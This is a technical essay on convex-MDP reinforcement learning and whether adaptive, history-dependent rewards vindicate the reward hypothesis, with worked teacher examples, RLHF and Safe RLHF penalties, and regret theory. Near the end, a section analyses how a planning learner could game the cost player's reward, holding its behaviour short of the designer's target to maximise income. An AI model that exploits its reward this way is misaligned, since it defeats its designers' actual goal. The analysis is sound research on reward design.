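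Follow-the-leader and another standard rule, online mirror descent, both have an average regret of order 1/√N under suitable assumptions. If the policy player's average regret is also of this order, so is the error of the average policy, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Follow-the-leader does much better for some goals, including the one in the teacher's example.

One assumption is that rewards stay within fixed limits. Negative entropy violates this assumption because −log d̄(s) grows without limit as a state's share falls to zero. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* avoids this by adding a small constant to each share before taking the logarithm, which slightly changes the goal.

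### How much experience it takes

The number of rounds greatly understates the experience needed, because each round may require many samples from the environment. Suppose first that the policy player solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in each round. Solving a standard problem to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. If the cost player's average regret over N rounds falls as 1/N, then about 1/ε rounds suffice, ignoring logarithms. Round k must then reach an accuracy of 1/k, which takes about k² samples, so the total over 1/ε rounds is of order 1/ε³. If the cost player's regret falls only as 1/√N, the same calculation gives 1/ε⁴.

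The policy player can instead make a single update in each round. Zahavy and colleagues analyse this for UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible transition rules and acts on the most favourable one. Its regret bound still holds when a known reward changes from round to round, and the number of steps needed is of order 1/ε², so halving the error requires about four times as much experience. The methods that solve a full problem in each round require eight or sixteen times as much. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that any standard algorithm can be adapted in the same way, but they prove it only for UCRL2 and cite a similar result for one other algorithm.

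They also note that all these bounds assume an "oracle" cost player, which is given the true occupancy measure of every policy. A real cost player has to estimate it from samples. If it collects fresh samples for each policy, the total rises to about 1/ε³ trajectories, even with the more efficient policy player. They conjecture that using all earlier experience to learn the transition rule, then computing occupancy measures from that rule, would bring the total back to 1/ε².

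Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025), in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, reach this rate for finite environments and episodes of fixed length. Their algorithm estimates the transition rule from all past episodes and computes the current policy's occupancy measure under that estimate. It then updates the policy using the gradient of f at that point, with a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried. Its total regret after T episodes grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to about 1/ε² episodes for an unchanging goal. The guarantee holds even if the goal changes arbitrarily between episodes.

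Marin Moreno and colleagues also consider a learner that observes only the value of the function f for each policy it tries. They prove that the average regret still goes to zero, but one of their two algorithms must be given the transition rule in advance and the other requires an extra assumption about the environment.

The November 2026 paper on linear function approximation proves a matching result for environments too large to list every state. It assumes a modest number of known features describe how the environment behaves. An algorithm that collects fresh trajectories for every policy needs about 1/ε⁴ of them, while one that reuses old trajectories needs about 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on how flexible the policies are. Standard reinforcement learning with such features also needs about 1/ε². In these settings, then, a convex goal may need more experience than a fixed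 reward, but the ratio stays bounded as the required accuracy increases, ignoring logarithms.

A changing reward is not the only efficient way to reach such goals. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), Brantley, Dudík and colleagues had already obtained a 1/ε² bound for problems with linear rewards and budgets. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and solves the whole constrained problem inside that model, so it never has to turn the goal into a scalar reward. The game's advantage is that a designer can reuse an ordinary reward-maximising learner.

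### An experiment with a deep-learning agent

Zahavy and colleagues tested the idea in one experiment, which they call a proof of concept. They used Impala, an agent that learns with a neural network, in a grid world called Deep Sea, which has a single positive reward that the agent finds only by taking exactly the right sequence of actions. They trained Impala to maximise the environment's reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure to at least half its maximum. They estimated the occupancy measure by counting visits to each state, and the cost player used the Follow the Leader algorithm.

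They compared this agent with ordinary Impala and with bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble of networks to track its uncertainty. Ordinary Impala did very poorly. The agent with the entropy constraint did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which surprised the researchers because their agent has no way to represent uncertainty.

This is evidence that a neural-network agent can learn from a reward that keeps changing, and that an entropy constraint can help it explore, but it is weak evidence for anything more general. The researchers used a basic agent without tuning it, tested it only in a simple grid world, and did not release their code. They also describe the use of such agents as heuristic, because the convergence theorem requires players with guaranteed low regret.

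### The average policy and the last policy

The theorem guarantees a good mixture of policies, but engineers usually want to deploy the final policy from training. In the ten-round run, that policy is "always a", which scores 0.09. More rounds would not help, because the policy player only returns "always a" or "always b".

Szepesvári shows a similar failure in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. His simulation has one state and two actions, and x is the probability of taking the first action. The goal is to make x as small as possible while keeping it at one half or more, so the solution is x = 1/2. The algorithm adjusts both x and the constraint's multiplier λ by small gradient steps on

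$$x + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - x\right).$$

If the steps for λ shrink faster than those for x, λ changes so slowly that x is in effect optimized for a fixed reward. x moves to 0 while λ is below 1 and to 1 while λ is above 1. Each time, the constraint then pushes λ back across 1, and x swings to the other extreme. If the steps for x shrink faster, λ adjusts to each small change in x, and x settles at 1/2, though slowly and with some oscillation. Szepesvári was surprised that nearly all the papers that used two learning speeds for constrained problems had made λ the slow variable. He had not seen a complete proof that making x the slow variable works in general.

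In a small environment, the designer can fix this directly by averaging the occupancy measures and computing the single randomising policy that matches the average. The designer must average the occupancy measures, not the action probabilities. For example, a mixture can split the robot's discounted time equally between rooms A and B by always staying in A with probability 4/9 and otherwise moving to B for good. The matching policy leaves A with probability 1/9 at each step. Averaging the action probabilities would raise that probability to 5/9, and the robot would spend only a sixth of its discounted time in A.

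The remedy is harder to apply with neural networks, because the occupancy measure is too large to write down and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. The designer can keep the mixture itself, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out two drawbacks. The designer has to store every policy from training, and the safety guarantee holds only on average over the random draw. Suppose room B is hazardous and a robot may spend at most half its discounted time there. The mixture above meets that limit on average, but five out of nine robots would go straight to B and spend 90 percent of their discounted time there.

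In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) looked for a method whose last policy converges. Three of the convex MDP paper's four authors worked on it. The team trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but earned no reward.

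They make the updates "optimistic" by following twice the current gradient minus the previous one, whereas an ordinary method follows the current gradient alone. This anticipates the other player's next update and damps the oscillation. They prove that both the policy and the multipliers then converge in finite constrained MDPs. In the walker task, the agent learned to walk on its knees.

Moskovitz and colleagues explain that this convergence is consistent with the lemma on fixed rewards. Although the reward approaches a fixed one as the multipliers converge, other policies may score equally well under that final reward, and only the path of training leads to the right one. In their control tasks, agents trained from the start on a fixed estimate of the optimal multipliers did worse than agents trained with the changing reward.

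Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one of the players optimistic is not enough in general, so the policy player can't remain an unmodified learner. The method therefore loses some of the main advantage of the original construction, which accepts any standard algorithm with low regret. Their proof does not cover neural networks, although they used them in most of their experiments.

Later methods have explicit convergence rates. Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of any constraint violation, and prove that the last policy comes within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. The same researchers later reduced this to about 1/ε³·⁵ in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The faster method gives the policy a bonus for randomising in each state, so each multiplier has a single best policy, which randomises.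 This removes the ties that cause the problem. In Szepesvári's example, both actions are equally good at λ = 1, and the bonus breaks the tie in favour of x = 1/2. But the bonus depends on the policy's own action probabilities, so it is not a fixed reward either.

These guarantees for the last policy apply to constrained MDPs. Moskovitz and colleagues left the extension to convex MDPs for future work, and the November 2026 result on linear function approximation still applies to a policy mixture.

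For some convex goals, the last policy converges without special measures. Suppose the teacher's program computes the reward from its current policy instead of its whole record, and raises x by a tenth of that reward in each round. Starting from 0.5, x moves to 0.54, 0.572, 0.598 and onward towards 0.7. The steps must be small, because if the program switched to the best policy for each new reward, it would alternate between "always a" and "always b", and even its average would settle at 50 percent. Changing the reward therefore does not always cause oscillation, which depends on how the two players update and on the shape of the goal.

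### Goals that are not convex

For a non-convex f, the conjugate still exists and the algorithm still runs. But the highest of the straight lines that stay below f now gives the largest convex function that lies nowhere above f, rather than f itself, so the players solve the game for that function. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the value of the game is still a lower bound on the best achievable value, and f at the average policy is an upper bound.

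The gap can be wide. Suppose the teacher wants a program that sets only new problems or only revision, not a mixture. The goal is then to minimise f(x) = x(1 − x), which is 0 at either extreme and peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5. The largest convex function below f on this range is zero everywhere. Once the program has tried both actions, the follow-the-leader reward is therefore zero for both, and nothing steers the program away from an equal split. That split gives the worst possible value, even though each policy in the mixture would be optimal on its own, and the algorithm then establishes only that the best achievable value lies between 0 and 0.25.

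Changing rewards can still be useful when the goal is not convex. DIAYN, which trains a set of diverse policies, has a nonconvex goal, and Zahavy and colleagues show that the follow-the-leader formula yields the reward DIAYN already uses. However, the convergence proof does not apply to nonconvex goals.

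## The case that an adaptive reward supports the claim

No author seems to have argued in print that the convex MDP result vindicates the reward hypothesis. The nearest remark leans the other way. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats convex goals as an extension of what scalar reward can express, and adds that even this extension does not cover every task. But one can build a serious argument for the favourable reading from the theorem and Sutton's own wording:

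1. The reward hypothesis asks for a "received scalar signal". It does not require the signal to be a fixed function of the current state and action.
2. For any convex goal f with bounded slopes in a finite MDP, a cost player can compute a scalar signal from f and the learner's record.
3. If the learner and the cost player both have low regret, the average of the learner's policies approaches the best achievable value of f.
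4. The learner needs only an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm, and it never sees f.
5. Scalar reward is enough for a goal if a designer can lead a reward-maximising learner to the goal by sending it a scalar signal alone.

Therefore, scalar reward is enough for every such goal.

The argument establishes that scalar reward is enough in the training sense, because its last premise defines that sense. The stating sense would require a stricter premise in its place, that some reward function ranks policies as the goal does, and the conclusion would no longer follow. The argument also has no bearing on whether reward maximisation explains intelligence. Premises 2 and 3 are mathematics, but there is still room to dispute what Sutton's wording allows, what the learner has to be told, and whether the hypothesis was about training a learner to reach a goal.

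### What "received" allows

Sutton's hypothesis requires the agent to maximise the expected sum of a scalar signal it receives, but doesn't restrict what that signal may depend on. Critics usually add a restriction. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, for example, proves that no "scalar, Markovian reward function" can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks (modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does). A defender of the favourable reading can accept these proofs and reply that the hypothesis doesn't require the reward to be Markovian.

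The definitions in *Reward is enough* help the defender because they are broad enough to cover adaptive rewards. Silver and colleagues define a reward as "a special scalar observation" that the environment emits at every step, and their formula for the environment lets each observation depend on the whole history of the interaction. They explicitly include environments that change over time and environments that contain other agents, which count as part of the environment from the learner's point of view. A cost player that reads the learner's record and sends back numbers meets this definition, as does a person who sends ratings or fills in questionnaires. These definitions belong to the newer hypothesis about intelligence, but Sutton co-wrote the paper, so they are fair evidence of how broadly he uses the word "reward".

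In the same pages, Silver and colleagues define a reinforcement learning problem by an environment, a reward signal and a cumulative objective, such as the sum of rewards or their average per step. This definition is a difficulty for the defender, because a learner in the convex MDP game has to do well against each round's reward, and that may differ from collecting as much reward as possible over all of training.

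### Rewards that a designer computes

Bowling and colleagues call a goal objective when someone other than the agent supplies the reward. The preferences then belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and bases the reward on them. The designer may see more than the agent does, including all of the agent's actions.

The designer also applies the discount before sending the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an event worth 1 produces a signal of 1 at the first step and about 0.39 at the tenth. So the learner can receive different numbers for the same event even though the underlying reward function never changes.

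This allowance extends, up to a point, to a reward based on the learner's earlier policies. The designer's observations could include a running count of the learner's visits to each state-action pair. The negative gradient of f at those visit frequencies would then be a function of the designer's latest observation, which is the form that Bowling and colleagues require. They use the same freedom in a problem about risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, but no reward based only on the present situation can teach it to do so. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the earlier outcome to the designer's observations solves the problem.

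In that example the memory covers a single run. The cost player's record covers many rounds, each with its own policy, so fitting it into the framework requires treating all of training as one long history. The designer's preferences then rank ways of learning, whereas the original goal ranked finished policies.

The framework also requires the total reward to rank behaviour as the designer does, and here the cost player's reward fails. Take the teacher who wants new problems 70 percent of the time. Let revision always earn 0, and let a round of new problems earn 1.4 minus twice their share so far (with no reward in the first round). Three programs that each run for ten rounds then compare as follows:

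| Program | Final share of new problems | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows each round's reward, as in the ten-round run | 70% | 0.95 |
| Sets a 70/30 mix in every round | 70% | 0 |
| Sets only revision for nine rounds, then only new problems | 10% | 1.4 |

The third program misses the target by a wide margin and earns the most reward. The convergence theorem still holds because the policy player responds to each round's reward without planning across rounds. But the total of these rewards does not express the teacher's preference. The allowance for objective goals therefore determines who may compute the reward and what data they may use, and the favourable reading needs more than that to support the claim in the stating sense.

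### What the learner has to be told

The premise that the learner needs no new algorithm holds fully in the version of the construction where the policy player solves a complete problem each round, because the reward stays fixed during the round. An ordinary method such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from the rewards it receives, can then find the best policy for that round. Zahavy and colleagues use this example and note that Q-learning will succeed if it runs long enough and explores suitably, though they claim nothing about its efficiency. The learner receives one number per step, with no indication that it comes from f.

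The faster version, in which the learner makes a single update per round, has the most efficient guarantee in the paper, but it gives the learner more information. The proof for UCRL2 assumes that the learner knows the current reward of every state-action pair before it acts, whereas Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" suggests a single number that arrives after each action. The full table of rewards still doesn't reveal f, only its slope at one point.

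### One update of an imitation learner

Engineers were already training agents on changing rewards before Zahavy and colleagues published their paper on convex MDPs. A table in the paper lists eleven kinds of problem and algorithm, with the goal, cost player and policy player for each. Only the first, standard reinforcement learning, has a fixed reward. The others include several forms of imitation, exploration that covers states evenly, and constrained reinforcement learning.

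GAIL, short for generative adversarial imitation learning, is a good one to follow through an update. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given piece of behaviour came from the learner or from the expert. The learner earns more for behaviour that the discriminator finds hard to attribute to the learner. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both kinds of behaviour and classifies them as well as possible, the reward is

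$$r(s,a) = -\log \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s,a)+d_E(s,a)},$$

where d is the learner's occupancy measure and d_E is the expert's.

Suppose an expert teacher sets new problems 70 percent of the time and revision the rest, while a program that should imitate the teacher currently sets new problems 50 percent of the time. The discriminator assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.42 that a new problem came from the program. For revision the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63. The program's rewards are therefore 0.88 for a new problem and 0.47 for revision, so the policy update shifts towards new problems. Suppose it raises their share to 60 percent. After the discriminator adjusts, the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.57 and the rewards become 0.77 and 0.56, so the advantage of new problems falls from 0.41 to 0.21. At 70 percent both probabilities are 0.5 and both rewards are 0.69, so the rewards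 no longer favour either choice.

Zahavy and colleagues derive this reward from their own formula. Apart from constants, it is the negative gradient of a convex goal, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the learner and the expert from their midpoint. Their table lists the simpler divergence of the learner from the expert, which has the same minimum. The learner in GAIL is a standard policy-optimisation method that receives only the reward. GAIL is therefore a direct instance of premise 4, and its inventors did not design it to make a point about the reward hypothesis.

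### Moving rewards in language models

Language models provide more recent examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores a language model's responses, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Designers usually also want the model to stay close to a reference model, the version from before this training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual formula. For each token (a word or part of a word), the reward includes the term

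$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})},$$

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model assign to the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, the model pays a charge of 0.14 for producing it. Before training, the charge was zero. So the same token in the same context earns a different reward as the model changes.

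The standard RLHF reward, which includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, is an adaptive reward like the one in the convex MDP construction. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, then scoring well while staying close to the reference model is a convex goal. Differentiating that goal gives exactly the RLHF reward, evaluated at the current policy instead of the average of past ones. Standard RLHF therefore uses a changing scalar reward to pursue a goal that in general has no equivalent fixed reward.

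Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, also changes the weight on a constraint. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and trains the language model to be helpful while keeping expected harm below a limit. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the method updates a multiplier λ during training and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. Harm therefore has half the weight at λ = 1 and three quarters at λ = 3.

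*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new algorithm on the same type of objective. In each round, the researchers sample a batch of prompts and use the language model's responses to adjust the multiplier ξ, which they keep between zero and a fixed maximum. They then score each response by its helpfulness minus ξ times its harm, and make one PPO update. For example, suppose one response has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, and a blander one has a helpfulness of 1 and no harm. At ξ = 0.5 the first scores higher, by 1.5 to 1, but at ξ = 1.5 the second scores higher, by 1 to 0.5. The researchers trained Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, and scored its responses with models of 7 billion parameters. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on a language model, but Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, so the result gives little evidence about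 how companies train their largest models.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) places many such methods in one framework, which alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier. The methods differ mainly in how far they improve the policy before updating the multiplier again. Some take a few gradient steps, and others nearly solve the problem for the current multiplier. Zahavy and colleagues draw the same distinction between policy players that make one update per round and those that find the best policy.

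Some methods based on Safe RLHF don't keep its moving multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* follows the same training procedure but replaces the multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty that applies only when the harm score is too high. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the Safe RLHF objective but adjusts the responses when someone uses the model. It finds the best multiplier by minimising a function of one variable. For a fixed multiplier, its theorem gives the best policy in closed form, as the reference model reweighted towards responses with a high net reward.

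A constant multiplier is enough here, which may seem to undercut the case for the claim. Suppose a model answers a prompt with response A or response B, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A scores 1 for both helpfulness and harm, and B scores 0 for both. The designer wants average harm to be at most 0.3, and the penalty for departing from the reference model has weight β = 1. For a multiplier λ, the best policy produces A and B in the ratio e^(1−λ) to 1. At λ = 1.85, the probability of A is 0.30, which meets the limit, and no other policy scores as well with that multiplier. Without the penalty, the best multiplier would be 1, and every policy would score the same.

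The penalty for departing from the reference model breaks the tie, but it depends on the model's current probabilities. If the designer froze the whole reward, including the penalty, at its final value, A and B would both receive −0.34 and tie again. So the multiplier can be constant once the designer knows its value, but the complete reward still has to change as the learner changes. In language-model training, this ordinary penalty therefore supports the favourable reading better than the adjustable multipliers of Safe RLHF do.

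### Rewards that adapt to a user

Silver and Sutton (2025) go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that future agents should learn mostly from the measurable consequences of their actions and less from people's advance judgements of those actions. They concede that an agent pursuing a single signal of this kind does not seem steerable towards whatever goal a user chooses. They therefore propose a reward that is built from measured signals and changes over time under the user's guidance. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a scalar reward.

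The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user could also report how satisfied they are, and the designers would use these reports to adjust the network. For example, if an assistant raised the user's step count but left them exhausted, a few complaints could lead the network to give less weight to steps and more to sleep. Silver and Sutton sketch this as one possible approach.

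The proposal is good evidence for premise 1 because it shows that the researcher who formulated the reward hypothesis accepts a reward function that changes while the agent learns, though it doesn't establish what he meant in 2004. The idea also has a precedent in a footnote to *Reward is enough*, where an agent's internal reward can differ from the design goal it serves.

But Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimisation, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. In a footnote, they add that one may view the feedback as "a singular reward function forming the agent's overall objective", which would make the adaptive reward a means of maximising a fixed one. The convex MDP construction also has two levels, but its top-level objective, f, is not a sum of rewards for individual steps. A Spanish learner can rate each lesson out of ten, and the ratings add up to a total.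 The teacher who wants a 70/30 mix can't rate a single problem this way, because whether it was a good choice depends on all the others. Silver and Sutton therefore support using adaptive rewards in training, but their footnote keeps the reward hypothesis in a form that doesn't fit the teacher's goal.

### Advice about research, or a claim about rewards

How far the favourable argument supports the claim also depends on how the reward hypothesis is interpreted. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári gives two interpretations. He takes it as advice that researchers should concentrate on single-objective problems because, given the present state of the field, this will bring the fastest progress. Under the narrower interpretation, it is a claim that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an intelligent agent to solve.

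If adaptive rewards let a reward-maximising learner serve as a component in solving constrained, imitation and exploration problems, then improving such learners helps with all of them. Szepesvári drew this conclusion from constrained problems a year before the convex MDP paper, and he did not think it was a coincidence that single-objective methods carried over. He took it as support for studying simple problems thoroughly before moving on to complex ones, though he added that researchers should apply this rule in moderation. Zahavy and colleagues similarly recommend using whichever standard algorithm already performs well in a particular domain to solve problems with convex goals there.

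Silver and colleagues make a similar case about multi-objective and risk-sensitive variants of reinforcement learning. They argue that solutions to specialised problems usually don't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also solve the special cases. The convex MDP theorem proves part of the second claim by giving an explicit recipe for using a reward maximiser on a large class of goals that look like special cases.

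Still, a theorem that shows reuse is possible does not necessarily show that it is the fastest method. Brantley and colleagues reached an equally good rate for constrained problems by planning directly with the constraints, and Moskovitz and colleagues had to modify the learner to make its last policy converge. Whether researchers should concentrate on single objectives depends on how such alternatives compare in practice, and the evidence so far is mixed.

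An adaptive reward does not support the narrower claim. Szepesvári says that constrained problems go directly against it, and the convex MDP construction does not change this, because it works by using many reward functions. Even the teacher's small problem, with one state and two actions, used seven different reward functions between the second and tenth rounds.

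## The objection that the reward depends on the agent's own past

In the teacher's example, every reward after the first round depends on what the program has already done. This supports four separate objections: the goal lies outside the reward, total reward ranks agents wrongly, the claim becomes trivial once any history-dependent reward counts, and an agent with enough foresight would miss the goal. The last objection weakens the favourable reading most and is the hardest to notice from the convergence proof.

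### Where the designer states the goal

In the convex MDP construction, only the cost player uses the goal f, and the learner never receives it. The critic concludes that the reward only transmits the task, much as a satnav's instructions guide a driver to an address without containing it.

The best reply is that someone outside the agent writes every reward function. A chess program that earns +1 for a win has no access to the designer's reasons for wanting wins either. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also starts with preferences, from which an algorithm constructs a reward function. If a reward could not define a task because the goal also existed in some other form, no reward could define a task.

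This answers the objection as it stands, but a single reward from the cost player still can't replace the preferences behind it, as a fixed reward can. Anyone with the table of fixed rewards and a model of the environment can compute every policy's return and recover the designer's ranking. The cost player, however, can produce the same reward for different targets. In round 3 of the ten-round run, a new problem earned 0.4 because the target was 70 percent and the share so far was 50 percent. It would have earned the same with a target of 90 percent and a share so far of 70 percent.

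Only the full rule, which gives a reward of 1.4 − 2x for a new problem when the share so far is x, identifies the goal. This reward is the negative slope of f at every point, so one can recover f up to a constant by integrating. The cost player's rule therefore specifies the task, but only because it is f in another form.

### The same act can earn different rewards

Suppose two programs both set a new problem, and revision always earns zero. If the first program has set new problems 80 percent of the time so far, it earns −0.2. If the second has set them 50 percent of the time, it earns 0.4. The order of play therefore changes the total reward even when it makes no difference to the goal. Here are three programs that each run for ten rounds, again with no reward in the first round:

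| Program | Final share of new problems | f | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems for seven rounds, then revision for three | 70% | 0 | −3.60 |
| Revision for three rounds, then new problems for seven | 70% | 0 | 3.77 |
| Revision for all ten rounds | 0% | 0.49 | 0 |

The first two programs both meet the target exactly, but their totals differ by more than 7. The program that sets only revision misses the target by as much as possible and still has a higher total than the first.

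A defender can correctly reply that the theorem compares policies within a round, not totals across agents. All the candidates in a round face the same record and therefore the same reward, so different pasts don't prevent the algorithm from converging.

Even within a round, the reward is only a rough guide to f. In round 4 of the ten-round run, the share so far was 67 percent and a new problem earned 0.07. The policy "always a" earned the most and moved the share to 75 percent. A 70/30 policy would have earned less but moved the share to 67.5 percent, which is closer to the target. The reward reflects the slope of f at the current record, so it shows which way the share should move but not how far.

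The reply therefore answers the objection only if "scalar reward is enough" is meant in the training sense. The total reward still doesn't express the teacher's goal, so someone who wants to compare two finished programs has to use f instead.

### Whether every behaviour would count

If a reward may depend on the past in any way, a designer can induce any deterministic behaviour by rewarding the agent for copying it. Suppose a teacher wants a program to repeat a schedule of seven new problems followed by three revision problems. The reward is 1 whenever the program's next choice matches the schedule, and 0 otherwise. A program that can keep its place in the schedule will follow it exactly. The same method works for any other schedule, including a pointless one, so the claim that every behaviour can be produced by some reward would be true but uninformative about goals.

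Bowling and colleagues point out a similar problem for preferences. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis holds trivially, because the reward at each step can be set to the resulting change in utility. They note that such a reward generally requires complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

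"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" requires the reward to depend only on the most recent experience. The paper proves that this restriction amounts to a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. The axiom says that when the same event is placed before any two possible futures, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the event but not on the two futures.

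The teacher's goal violates this axiom. Suppose the teacher scores each run separately by the squared distance between its share of new problems and 70 percent, so that lower scores are better. In a run of one problem, a new problem (0.09) is better than revision (0.49). But if the run has already begun with a new problem, revision (a 50 percent share, scoring 0.04) is better than another new problem (a 100 percent share, scoring 0.09). The preference reverses, so the factor would have to be negative.

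Some goals violate the axiom, which keeps the reward hypothesis informative. But the axiom also excludes the cost player's rewards, unless the designer's latest observation includes the learner's record. A defender of adaptive rewards needs a restriction that excludes rewards for copies but allows the cost player's rewards.

One possible test is whether the designer can compute the reward from f and a running average of the learner's visits, without using the solution. The copying reward fails this test because the designer has to choose the behaviour first. The follow-the-leader reward passes because it needs only the slope of f at the current average, and the same formula works for every smooth convex goal. The cost player also stores only one average for each state-action pair and the number of rounds so far, which is far less than the full history.

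With this restriction, the claim that adaptive rewards are enough is false for some goals. If the teacher wants either only new problems or only revision, the follow-the-leader reward can leave the program at an equal split, which is the worst possible outcome. The convex MDP theorem is therefore more informative than the statement that some history-dependent reward exists, because it identifies a large class of goals for which one general method works.

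### An agent that plans around the cost player

So far the learner has treated each reward as given. Suppose instead that the program can work out how its choices affect later rewards. If revision earns zero and the program keeps the share of new problems at x, a new problem earns 1.4 − 2x in every round after the first. The program's income per round is then

$$x\,(1.4 - 2x).$$

This is largest at x = 0.35, where the program earns 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 per round. At the target of 0.7 it earns zero. A program that maximises its long-run reward therefore holds the share at half the target, to keep the reward for each new problem high. This leaves f at 0.1225, which is worse than setting only new problems, which gives f = 0.09.

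This calculation follows directly from the algorithm's reward formula, but nobody seems to have published it. Zahavy and colleagues do not consider a learner of this kind. Their simplest policy player will "simply ignore the history and play the best option on the current round".

The steady share of 35 percent gives the highest income the program can sustain indefinitely. If the program knows when training will end, it can earn more by saving the new problems for later, when its record of revision has made them valuable. Over a long run, a program that sets revision for the first half and new problems for the second half earns about 0.39 per round and ends with a share of 50 percent.

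The size of the effect also depends on how the reward is written, even when the change makes no difference to a learner without foresight. The teacher's goal is equivalent to imitating an expert who sets new problems 70 percent of the time. The usual imitation reward, the expert's frequencies minus the learner's, gives 0.7 − x for a new problem and x − 0.7 for revision. The difference between the two is still 1.4 − 2x, so a learner without foresight has the same best policy in each round. But a program that plans ahead now receives (0.7 − x)(2x − 1) per round, which is largest at x = 0.6, still short of the target but by much less than before.

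The objection applies to some convex goals, including imitation by squared distance, but not to all. Under the reward for even exploration, −log d̄(s) − 1, an agent that keeps a steady division of its time earns on average the entropy of that division minus 1, so it earns the most by exploring evenly, as the designer intended. Similarly, the average penalty in standard RLHF is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is the quantity the designer wants to limit. Under GAIL's reward, which also avoids the problem, a program that imitates the expert teacher earns 0.67 per round at a steady share of 50 percent and 0.69 at 70 percent.

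The defender's best reply is that the convergence theorem excludes the planning program because the theorem requires a learner with low regret. If the program chooses a new problem a steady 35 percent of the time, the reward for that choice is 0.7 in every round. Given those rewards, "always a" would have earned 0.7 per round, while the program earns only 0.245, so its average regret stays at 0.455. If the learner solves a separate problem in each round and has no stake in later rounds, it also gains nothing by planning ahead.

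Both points are correct, but they change what the theorem is about. The learner has to maximise each reward in turn and ignore its own effect on the next one. When the reward is fixed, getting better at maximising total reward always helps the designer, but when the teacher adapts the reward, a learner that gets better at maximising its total over training ends up further from the goal.

### Two kinds of regret

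The theorem can exclude the planning program because its measure of regret holds the other player's moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this measure loses much of its meaning when the other player reacts. They write the loss in round t as ℓ_t(x₁, …, x_t), so that it can depend on the player's whole sequence of actions. Ordinary regret over T rounds, compared with always playing y, is

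$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t) - \ell_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\big].$$

In the second term, the adversary still reacts to the player's real past, and only the current action changes. Arora and colleagues call this "not a feasible situation", since it would require the player to use y in secret. They define policy regret by replacing the past as well:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \ell_t(y,\dots,y)\big].$$

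In each case, the player's regret is the value for the best y. The two measures disagree completely about the teacher's program. Ordinary regret credits "always a" with 0.7 per round when the program holds its share at 35 percent. But a program that really set nothing but new problems would have a record of 100 percent and would earn −0.6 per round. If the comparison includes every constant mix of the two actions, the long-run averages are:

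| Program | Income per round | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the share at 35% | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0 |
| Follows each round's reward and reaches 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.245 |

So for this goal, the learner that the designer needs is one that does badly by the more realistic measure.

Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Suppose that after one particular first action, an adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. A player who takes that action has zero ordinary regret, because all actions within each round have the same loss. But the player's policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since a different first action would have avoided all the losses.

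If the adversary's losses depend only on the last few rounds, the player can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and treat the average loss as a single observation. This converts an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T into one whose policy regret grows as T^(2/3). The result does not cover the follow-the-leader cost player, which averages over the entire record. But a program that knows the reward formula doesn't need batching, because it can calculate the best share.

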